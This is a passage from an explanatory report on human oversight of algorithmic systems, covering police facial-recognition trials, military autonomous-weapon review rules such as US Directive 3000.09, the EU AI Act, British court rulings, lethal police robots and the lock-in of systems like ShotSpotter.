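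But the way the operations ran made a stop more likely than it should have been, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene". Senior officers stressed human judgement in briefings, but one also told the team that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". To avoid losing people in the crowd, control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room eventually rejected the match. When staff in the van disagreed about a match, the policy became to intervene. On one occasion the radios and tablets failed, so an officer ran out of the van and stopped someone, who turned out to be the wrong person. A calmer look at the two pictures later revealed important differences.

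Raising the software's match threshold could have prevented many of these mistakes and protected more people than the officers' checks did. The trials used a threshold of 0.55, and Fussey and Murray list the score of every match at the four operations in Soho and Romford. All nine wrong stops there had scores of 0.60 or below, while six of the eight correct ones had scores of 0.61 or above. A slightly higher threshold would therefore have avoided all nine wrong stops and lost two correct ones. There were too few stops to establish the best setting, but the results are consistent with the National Physical Laboratory's later finding that false alerts fall steeply as the threshold rises.

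### Can a human check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithmic fairness, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. He thinks the policies may then do harm, because a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and so helps governments to adopt it. A police force using a system like the one in the London trials could point to the officers in the van as a safeguard and never ask whether 0.55 is a reasonable threshold.

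Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human check works. An army could gather some of that evidence in exercises by adding known mistakes to the queue of targets and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they catch only three out of 100, the check does almost nothing to stop mistakes.

This evidence does not show that removing the reviewers would be safer. Without a check, the London officers would have tried to stop up to 16 more people, probably almost all of them wrongly. Green himself mentions a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His argument is stronger against treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety than against relying on a check that testing has shown to work.

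Training is the most common proposal for improving these checks. After the Patriot shootdowns, an army research team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The West Point results give this some support. But training helps only if it teaches the right thing, and the Patriot crews had been trained to trust the software.

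Displays could also show how uncertain the software is. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. So people with the right background can use information about reliability, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were right equally often, and the cadets were influenced by a label that did not reflect a difference in accuracy. Before an army displays confidence scores, it should check that targets scored at 90 percent are correct about 90 percent of the time.

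Another idea is to make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which techniques for making people think more analytically reduced overreliance on AI. Yet participants in their own study answered before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it. Deciding first probably helps more when the reviewer can re-examine the evidence afterward.

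A second reviewer can help a lot or make things worse, depending on the rule for combining the two decisions. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 40 percent of false matches and correctly accepts 90 percent of true ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 90% |
| Both must agree | 16% | 81% |
| Either can order a stop | 64% | 99% |

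The Met intended street officers with handheld devices to provide a second check, so that a stop would require both reviewers to agree, as in the table's middle row. In practice, either reviewer's decision was enough, as in the last row, because the street officers never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone and often overruled decisions not to. At the final trial, the street officers' decision was the deciding one in at least five stops, three of which were wrong. Two reviewers looking at the same pair of photographs will also tend to make the same mistakes, so even requiring both to agree would help less than the table suggests.

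A person and a machine can do better together than either could alone if they make different mistakes. In London, no officer could have compared every face in a crowd with a long watchlist, but the software reported false matches that an officer could reject at a glance. Most of the stops were still wrong, so the combined system was not good enough. The advantage shrinks when the reviewer sees only the software's output, such as a score next to a name, because the reviewer then has little chance of noticing what the software missed.

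## What rules and reviews bind armed forces?

Armed forces mostly check their own AI. International law requires most states to review a new weapon before they field it, but they do not have to show anyone the result. The best-known national policy, US Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice. It exempts others and does not cover targeting software such as Maven. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

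### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing the radar-hunting munition would ask whether any treaty bans it and whether a user can reliably direct it at military targets.

The rules and reviews that apply to a weapon can depend on where troops use it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat in deep water, listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at any it detected. Nobody supervised it, but the risk to civilians was extremely low because it ignored surface ships and there was nothing civilian at that depth. An equally autonomous weapon on a road would need a very different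 review.

Each state runs its own reviews. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but its own rules require a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. Australia has hosted two expert meetings on good practice in legal reviews and is publishing the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such meetings can spread better methods, but they don't let one state inspect another's weapons.

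Software is hard to review because it keeps changing. To be 95 percent sure that a munition attacks the wrong object in fewer than one trial in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If engineers update the recognition software every month, repeating the trials after each update would take 36,000 trials a year. Only simulation makes that many affordable, and a simulation contains only the objects and situations that its designers thought of.

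The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reflects this compromise. After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and they should use simulation whenever feasible. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. That is sensible, but each correction creates a version that differs from the one the lawyers reviewed.

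A modified weapon needs new senior approval only if it has changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Twenty small updates might each stay below that threshold, even if together they make the weapon behave quite differently. The armed service that owns the weapon submits it for approval, and can ask a working group for advice on whether approval is needed.

These rules may not cover decision-support software at all. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that ranks targets on a screen falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would apply the rules closer to the point where targets are chosen, which matters because a list like Lavender's can influence thousands of strikes. This is harder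 with a platform like Maven, which has many other functions, but reviewers could limit themselves to the functions that propose targets, rank them or estimate civilian harm.

### Who can stop an American weapon

The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last published a revision in January 2023. An autonomous weapon that needs the full senior review passes through these stages:

| Stage | Who can stop it | What they check |
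|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and research, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review |
| Testing | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for major programmes | Whether the tests are realistic |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Test results, training, final legal review |
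| In use | Commanders and operators | Whether the use fits the approval, and whether to deactivate the weapon |

All three officials must approve at each review, so any one of them can block the weapon. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design exists, so engineers can experiment first. But a service cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype, because the directive counts a prototype in operational use as fielded.

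The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can differ across weapons and types of warfare. Human judgement here covers how, when, where and why troops use a weapon. The directive does not require a human operator to be "in the loop", but a Defense Department official repeated the common mistake that it does, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

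The flexibility makes sense because a ship's gun with nine seconds to fire needs a different kind of supervision from a munition that searches for two hours. But a standard this loose also gives an official little basis for refusing a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for leaving key terms ambiguous. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 to 24 pages without imposing major new limits.

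Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships, and fire only at equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include jammers.

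The first exemption depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose among them. Selecting only a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not enough, so a munition that searches for any radar of a given type needs senior approval.

The second exemption covers ship guns such as the Phalanx. It also seems to cover a supervised Patriot battery in automatic mode, although Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review, but no group of senior officials has to consider whether the crews can supervise them properly. An exempt weapon needs senior approval before a commander can use it in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

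The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The waiver removes the two rounds of senior approval and the checks that go with them, but other parts of the directive still require testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgement.

Senior officials have sometimes rejected autonomous weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a munition that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. A radio link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

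What the formal review has achieved is less clear. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The services may have built no weapons that needed it, or designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Later that year, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell which weapons officials have approved or rejected.

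### Faster buying and fielding in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that put speed first. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what its users intend. Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The text of Directive 3000.09 did not change.

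Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for the rewrite and requires annual reviews after that. It also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions, not a complete overhaul.

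The memorandum calls both for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, dismissed the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. For weapons, much depends on how the Pentagon interprets that word. A munition that an operator can recall in flight meets the definition. A munition that engineers can only reprogram before the next flight arguably meets it too, though that would not help people beneath the first flight.

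Hegseth has also reorganised how the Pentagon buys and fields these weapons. In July he created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). A November memo was meant to shorten the approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). By 2 December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single manager is easier to hold responsible than many offices, but removing approvals also leaves fewer points at which someone can refuse.

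A defence ministry has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. It can refuse a munition that has no abort link, or demand that targeting software record every recommendation. After signing, such changes cost more and the supplier has less reason to agree. Under the new memorandum, this influence serves mainly to keep systems running, because contracts must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on.

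The Pentagon's deadline for speeding up AI purchases comes before its deadlines for assessing AI. The memorandum gave officials until early October 2026 to update their purchasing procedures so that the newest models arrive quickly. The standard framework for assessing models isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. Maven has well over the 500 users that make a system "major", so its assessment could come almost two years after the US military used it to help choose targets in Iran.

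### What Congress can see

Those assessment deadlines come from Congress, which has used its annual defence authorisation acts to demand more information about military AI:

| Act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain it |
| 2025 | Report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed |
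| 2026 | Notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. This is an improvement on the Pentagon's silence in 2023, at least for committee members. But Congress learns of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has granted it. At the pace of the war on Iran, the military could use a weapon heavily before the committees heard of its waiver.

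The 2026 act also requires a committee of senior officials to write a policy on the risks of advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law. People would have to be able to supervise weapons and intervene or end an attack, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. Read literally, the supervision requirement would rule out a drone with no antenna, like the Molniyas that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia.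 The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

Putting the process into law would prevent a defense secretary from rewriting it, which is possible while it exists only in a directive. The House version is weaker and leaves more to the Pentagon, although a draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act, which had not become law by early December.

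New rules also need people to enforce them. The Senate draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to establish that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. This would give the office more weapons to check, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

Individual members of Congress can write to ask questions, but officials don't have to answer. A week after Trump's order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians to get the host country to expel American forces. That risk gives even a government that cares only about military power a reason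 to test carefully.

Trump's memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so someone injured by an untested weapon cannot sue on the ground that the Pentagon ignored the memorandum.

### Britain, China and the voluntary declaration

Britain uses stronger words than the United States. Its Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and its wider policy aims for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Control" suggests more than "judgment", since a commander can use good judgment at launch and have no control an hour later. But "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate", so the difference in wording doesn't guarantee that either military would reject a weapon the other accepted.

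China is best known for supporting a treaty ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, a position that doesn't address how its own forces approve weapons. It lists five features of unacceptable weapons, including the capacity to kill indiscriminately. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service point out that a weapon with that capacity would already be illegal, because it could not comply with humanitarian law. The policy therefore places almost no new limit on what China may build. Australia, which like the United States opposes a ban, has focused on improving legal reviews, which apply to weapons that states want.

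The main voluntary commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. It is not legally binding, and it affirms that military AI must comply with international law, which states already had to obey. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including Russia or China, and the Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026. The declaration can still be useful if officials cite it at home when they request money for testing or refuse to approve a weapon.

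## What rules bind the police?

European Union law bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and emergencies. Courts in England and Wales have allowed it where a force has clear written rules, and in November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on its use. The United States mostly leaves regulation to cities and states. Few of these rules deal with armed robots, although police in Dallas killed a man with one in 2016.

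### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) has banned most live facial recognition by police since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the system identifies people at a distance, in real time, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay. A shop that scans faces on its own behalf to catch thieves falls outside the ban, though other duties apply.

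Police may still use live recognition for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life; and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it and a court or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Unless they are responding to a terrorist threat, they must also be looking for a specific person. The fixed cameras in Croydon, which compared passers-by with a general watchlist for months, would be very hard to justify under these rules.

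Article 14 of the Act, reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, also requires at least two trained people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In the London trials, by contrast, either officer's decision was enough. National law can drop the second check for police if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Even then, police can't rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

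The AI Act restricts retrospective searches less than real-time ones, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. The Act classes retrospective searches as "high-risk", so police may use them if they meet duties on testing, records and human oversight. Police tracking a known suspect through recorded video will need approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. They will not need it for a first search to identify an unknown suspect, which is the usual reason to search custody photographs.

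The Act bans only some kinds of crime prediction. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists individual risk assessments for law enforcement among them. The ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime when those predictions rest solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover software that helps an officer assess someone whom objective facts already link to a crime. It also does not cover most predictions about places, so a European police force could still use something like PredPol. Chicago's list is harder to classify, because its method looks like profiling but it was also meant to predict who would be shot, and the ban does not mention victims.

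Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers the two-person check but not the ban on live recognition.

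Public authorities have longer, until 2 August 2030, to make systems already in use comply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. A police force that starts using a face-search system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses it, so it does not cover targeting software such as Maven. If police borrow an army's face-recognition system to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use. The boundary with national security is less clear, because an intelligence service and a police force might scan the same railway station for the same terrorist suspect, and only the police would need approval under the Act. Governments can therefore avoid some of its limits by giving the job to a different agency, although privacy laws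 may still apply.

### Britain since the Bridges case

Judges, not Parliament, have set the main limits on live facial recognition in England and Wales. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, had twice been near South Wales Police's cameras in Cardiff, once on a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and once at a defence exhibition. The force had used the cameras about 50 times and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces.

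Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The first was that officers had too much discretion. Human rights law allows police to interfere with someone's private life only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, but no clear rules governed where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The watchlists had included people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes, a category that could cover almost anyone.

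The second ground was that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software treated people differently by race or sex. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider in advance whether a policy might discriminate, so this failure was unlawful even though the court saw no clear evidence that the software was biased. The third ground was a data-protection assessment that wrongly assumed the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy.

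Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor, and that a minor effect does not carry more weight because many other people share it. That last point is questionable, since a minor effect on each of 500,000 people can add up to a large one. The ruling on proportionality also meant that police could keep using the cameras if they wrote better rules and tested for bias.

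In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court reviewed the rules that London's police then wrote. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge had stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because facial recognition software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy still left officers too much choice.

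The court disagreed in April 2026. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, for security at major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval. The judges called these rules "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer.

The ruling does not endorse the technology in general. The Met adopted the policy seven months after it stopped Thompson, so the court did not judge the rules in force that day. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had neglected its duty to consider discrimination. The court therefore did not decide whether 962 arrests justify three million scans. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police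 live facial recognition policy*.

The government now wants a specific law. It consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 and replied on 4 November. Its reply, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promises a framework for police and other public bodies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police technology will need independent tests for bias and that a new watchdog will oversee it. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system.

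One proposed limit may be weak, because it would allow police to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area, which is nearly always true of a busy London street. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on these systems, welcomed the plans on 17 November but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The money for 40 more camera vans came before the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had reached Parliament.

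### The American patchwork

The US Congress has passed no general law on police use of face recognition, so the rules depend mostly on where someone is. San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police from using the technology in 2019. Santa Cruz, also in California, banned predictive policing a year later. Other places allow face recognition under conditions, and they put the limits at different points:

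| Place | Main limit on face recognition |
|---|---|
| San Francisco (2019) | City police may not use it |
| Washington State (2020) | Police generally need a warrant or an emergency to identify or track people live |
| Maine (2021) | Police need probable cause that the person committed a serious crime, and must ask the FBI or the state's licensing office to search |
| Detroit (2024) | Police may not arrest someone because of a match alone |

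A rule like Detroit's can only stop police from relying on a false match, not prevent one. Even that can be hard, because a line-up may seem to confirm the match while adding little evidence. The software chose someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness who sees that person's photograph in a line-up may well pick it. Detroit's policy, which came out of a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, therefore also forbids a line-up based only on a match.

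City bans bind the city's own departments but not federal agents who work there. Federal agencies mostly follow internal rules. A 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive barred using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement action, yet immigration officials later described Mobile Fortify matches as "definitive". An agency can drop or ignore its own directive much more easily than a statute, and the people it detains may have no way to enforce the directive.

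In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to provide human oversight. Agencies can waive these requirements, and the requirements do not apply to city and state police.

### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army veteran, shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him for hours. They then fixed about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. It was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. Officers steered the robot, chose the target and triggered the explosion, so it was not an autonomous weapon system.

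The police chief, David Brown, said that the other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. Johnson had fired at officers during the standoff and said that he had planted bombs, so there was a strong argument that killing him protected life. But the law-enforcement standard also requires that nothing less would have worked. Police might have waited longer or used the robot to deliver tear gas. The explosion also gave Johnson no last chance to surrender, which an officer with a raised gun might have given him.

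The Dallas police improvised their method that night. San Francisco debated police use of lethal robots in advance, because a 2021 California law requires elected officials to approve police policies on military-style equipment, including robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. Only a few of the most senior officers could authorise this. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to the robots but might attach explosives.

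After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later. It banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The policy had covered only robots that a person controls, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have settled the dispute.

One very good argument for remote control is that it gives police more time to decide whether to shoot. A man with a knife who stands 6 metres from an officer can reach her in a second and a half if he runs at 4 metres a second, so she may have to shoot before she knows what he intends. If a robot stands in her place, its operator can wait, because a mistake risks the machine and not the officer's life. The operator can talk to the man, look again at what he is holding and consult a colleague.

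The same argument limits when the robot may kill. If nobody is within the man's reach, shooting him protects no one, and police can keep waiting. Remote lethal force is easiest to justify when the suspect threatens other people, such as hostages. An operator may also use force more readily from a distance, or misread poor video. So the case for sending robots into dangerous places is much stronger than the case for arming them.

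### Could a robot decide to use force?

In an autonomous weapon, software would have to do what the operator does in that example. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) examines whether software could meet the law-enforcement standard.

Human Rights Watch argued that a robot could misjudge whether force is necessary, because software may detect a gun but misread a person's tone or expression. Someone facing a robot may also not know how to behave, and the robot may treat their fear as a threat. To keep force proportionate, officers have to weigh such things as a suspect's mental state and demands, often in situations that no programmer foresaw. To keep lethal force as a last resort, police need to be able to talk people into giving up, and Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine doing this as well as a person.

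Some of this argument depends on predictions about technology, and the last prediction already looks less secure because language models can now hold long conversations, though persuading an armed man to surrender is much harder. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded a campaign for a treaty against these weapons, also tends to compare the machine with a good officer, though it accepts that real officers sometimes commit egregious violations and that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger. A robot could be programmed never to fire first to save itself, which no one can ask of a person.

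Its argument is strongest for protests. Peaceful demonstrators may wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons, and someone throwing a punch may be defending themselves against a counter-protester. In large crowds, a very low error rate would still be dangerous. Even the Met's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in a year. A false alert usually delays someone by a few minutes, whereas a robot might shoot them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

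Police also have less to gain from autonomy than armies do. Few suspects can jam a radio link, police can run a cable to a robot outside a building, and they don't need to control a thousand drones at once. The main remaining advantage is speed. At a mass shooting, software might return fire a few seconds sooner than an operator could, which could save lives. But it would have to distinguish the gunman from an off-duty officer or bystander shooting back.

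## Why is a system hard to withdraw once it is in use?

Organisations often sign long contracts for a system, rearrange their work around it and stop using older methods before anyone has measured how well it works. Chicago switched off ShotSpotter, its gunshot detection system, in September 2024, but by November 2026 the city council was pressing the mayor's officials to buy a replacement. Los Angeles police used PredPol's crime predictions for about nine years without being able to tell whether the predictions reduced crime. Withdrawing a system can also be a mistake. One uncertain estimate suggests that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year.

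### Easy to change or easy to judge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. For example, a police force can easily reject face-recognition software before signing the contract, but it learns how often the software flags the wrong people only after officers have used it for months.

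The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled one way in which dependence builds up, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose that police forces are choosing between two mapping systems, A and B. Each sale makes a system more useful to the next buyer, because the maker fixes faults and more officers know how to use it:

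| Forces that have already bought the system | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |

The first force chooses A, because 10 is more than 6. The second also chooses A, which is now worth 11, while B still has no users and is worth 6. Every later force does the same. The sixth gets a value of 15 from A, but would have got 21 from B if the first five had all bought B. Each force chose the option that was worth more to it at the time, and none can gain by switching alone. In Arthur's fuller model, buyers have different tastes and arrive in random order, so luck can give one technology an early lead. Once the lead is big enough, even buyers whose tastes favor the other technology choose the leading one.

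The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that lock-in to a clearly worse product should be rare, because someone can profit by persuading buyers to switch. That is a good objection when buyers can tell which product is better, but buyers of gunshot detection systems mostly can't.

### Contracts that outrun the evidence

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts. An algorithm picks out bangs that resemble gunfire and works out where they came from, partly by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. An employee of the manufacturer, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

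Chicago had tried gunshot detection in the early 2000s and judged it too expensive and ineffective. It tested ShotSpotter in a few areas in 2012 and signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018. The city based the deal on Louisville's contract instead of seeking its own bids, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The police asked for an extension nine months before the contract was due to end, and the city soon granted two more years. The inspector general's report came out on 24 August 2021, five days after the original contract would have expired.

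Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share was 10.9 percent. About 2 percent of the alerts led to a documented stop. The inspector general also found signs that frequent alerts in an area changed how some officers treated the people there.

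SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* pointed out that this does not mean 90 percent of the alerts were false. A gunman may use a revolver, which leaves no casings behind, or officers may not look hard enough. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen's fairly favourable review for the conservative Manhattan Institute, cites figures from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where police found evidence of gunfire after 43 percent of alerts and proved only 1 percent false. The cause of the rest is unknown. Chicago's figures could therefore come from an accurate system whose alerts police followed up badly, or from one that mistook thousands of firecrackers for gunfire.

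SoundThinking's claim of 97 percent accuracy is inconclusive because it relies on the errors that police report, and police can rarely prove that a bang wasn't a gunshot. Tests with deliberate gunfire avoid this problem, at least for missed shots. VerBruggen lists detection rates from 70 percent in St. Louis to over 99 percent in Charleston. In Chicago, Type Investigations (2024) and the South Side Weekly found that the sensors routinely missed shootings in their coverage area. VerBruggen puts the missed share at about 20 percent of outdoor gunshots, though some of the missed shots may have come from guns too quiet to detect.

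Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. A month after taking office, he carried out an extension that his predecessor had agreed to. In February 2024 he announced that the city would drop the system, then extended the contract again hours before the city would have lost access. WTTW News' *Chicago Taxpayers to Spend an Additional $4.2M* (2024) reports that these last nine months were to cost $8.6 million, at a price per square mile 13 percent higher than before. With only hours left, the city couldn't bargain well. The extension also covered the Democratic National Convention and the summer, when shootings usually rise. If Johnson had switched the system off before then, he would have risked the blame for any violence that followed.

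### What else comes to depend on it

Johnson's office said the police needed those months to retrain staff and rework their district support centres. Analysts in these centres watched for ShotSpotter alerts and passed them to dispatchers, and many officers also received the alerts on their phones. ShotSpotter was therefore part of the city's emergency response, which made it harder to remove. In Los Angeles, MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* notes that Palantir software supplied information to both PredPol and another prediction programme, so ending either one would have left the shared system in place. The US military's Maven replaced six to ten older systems, so the military would have to restore those systems or find new ones if it withdrew Maven.

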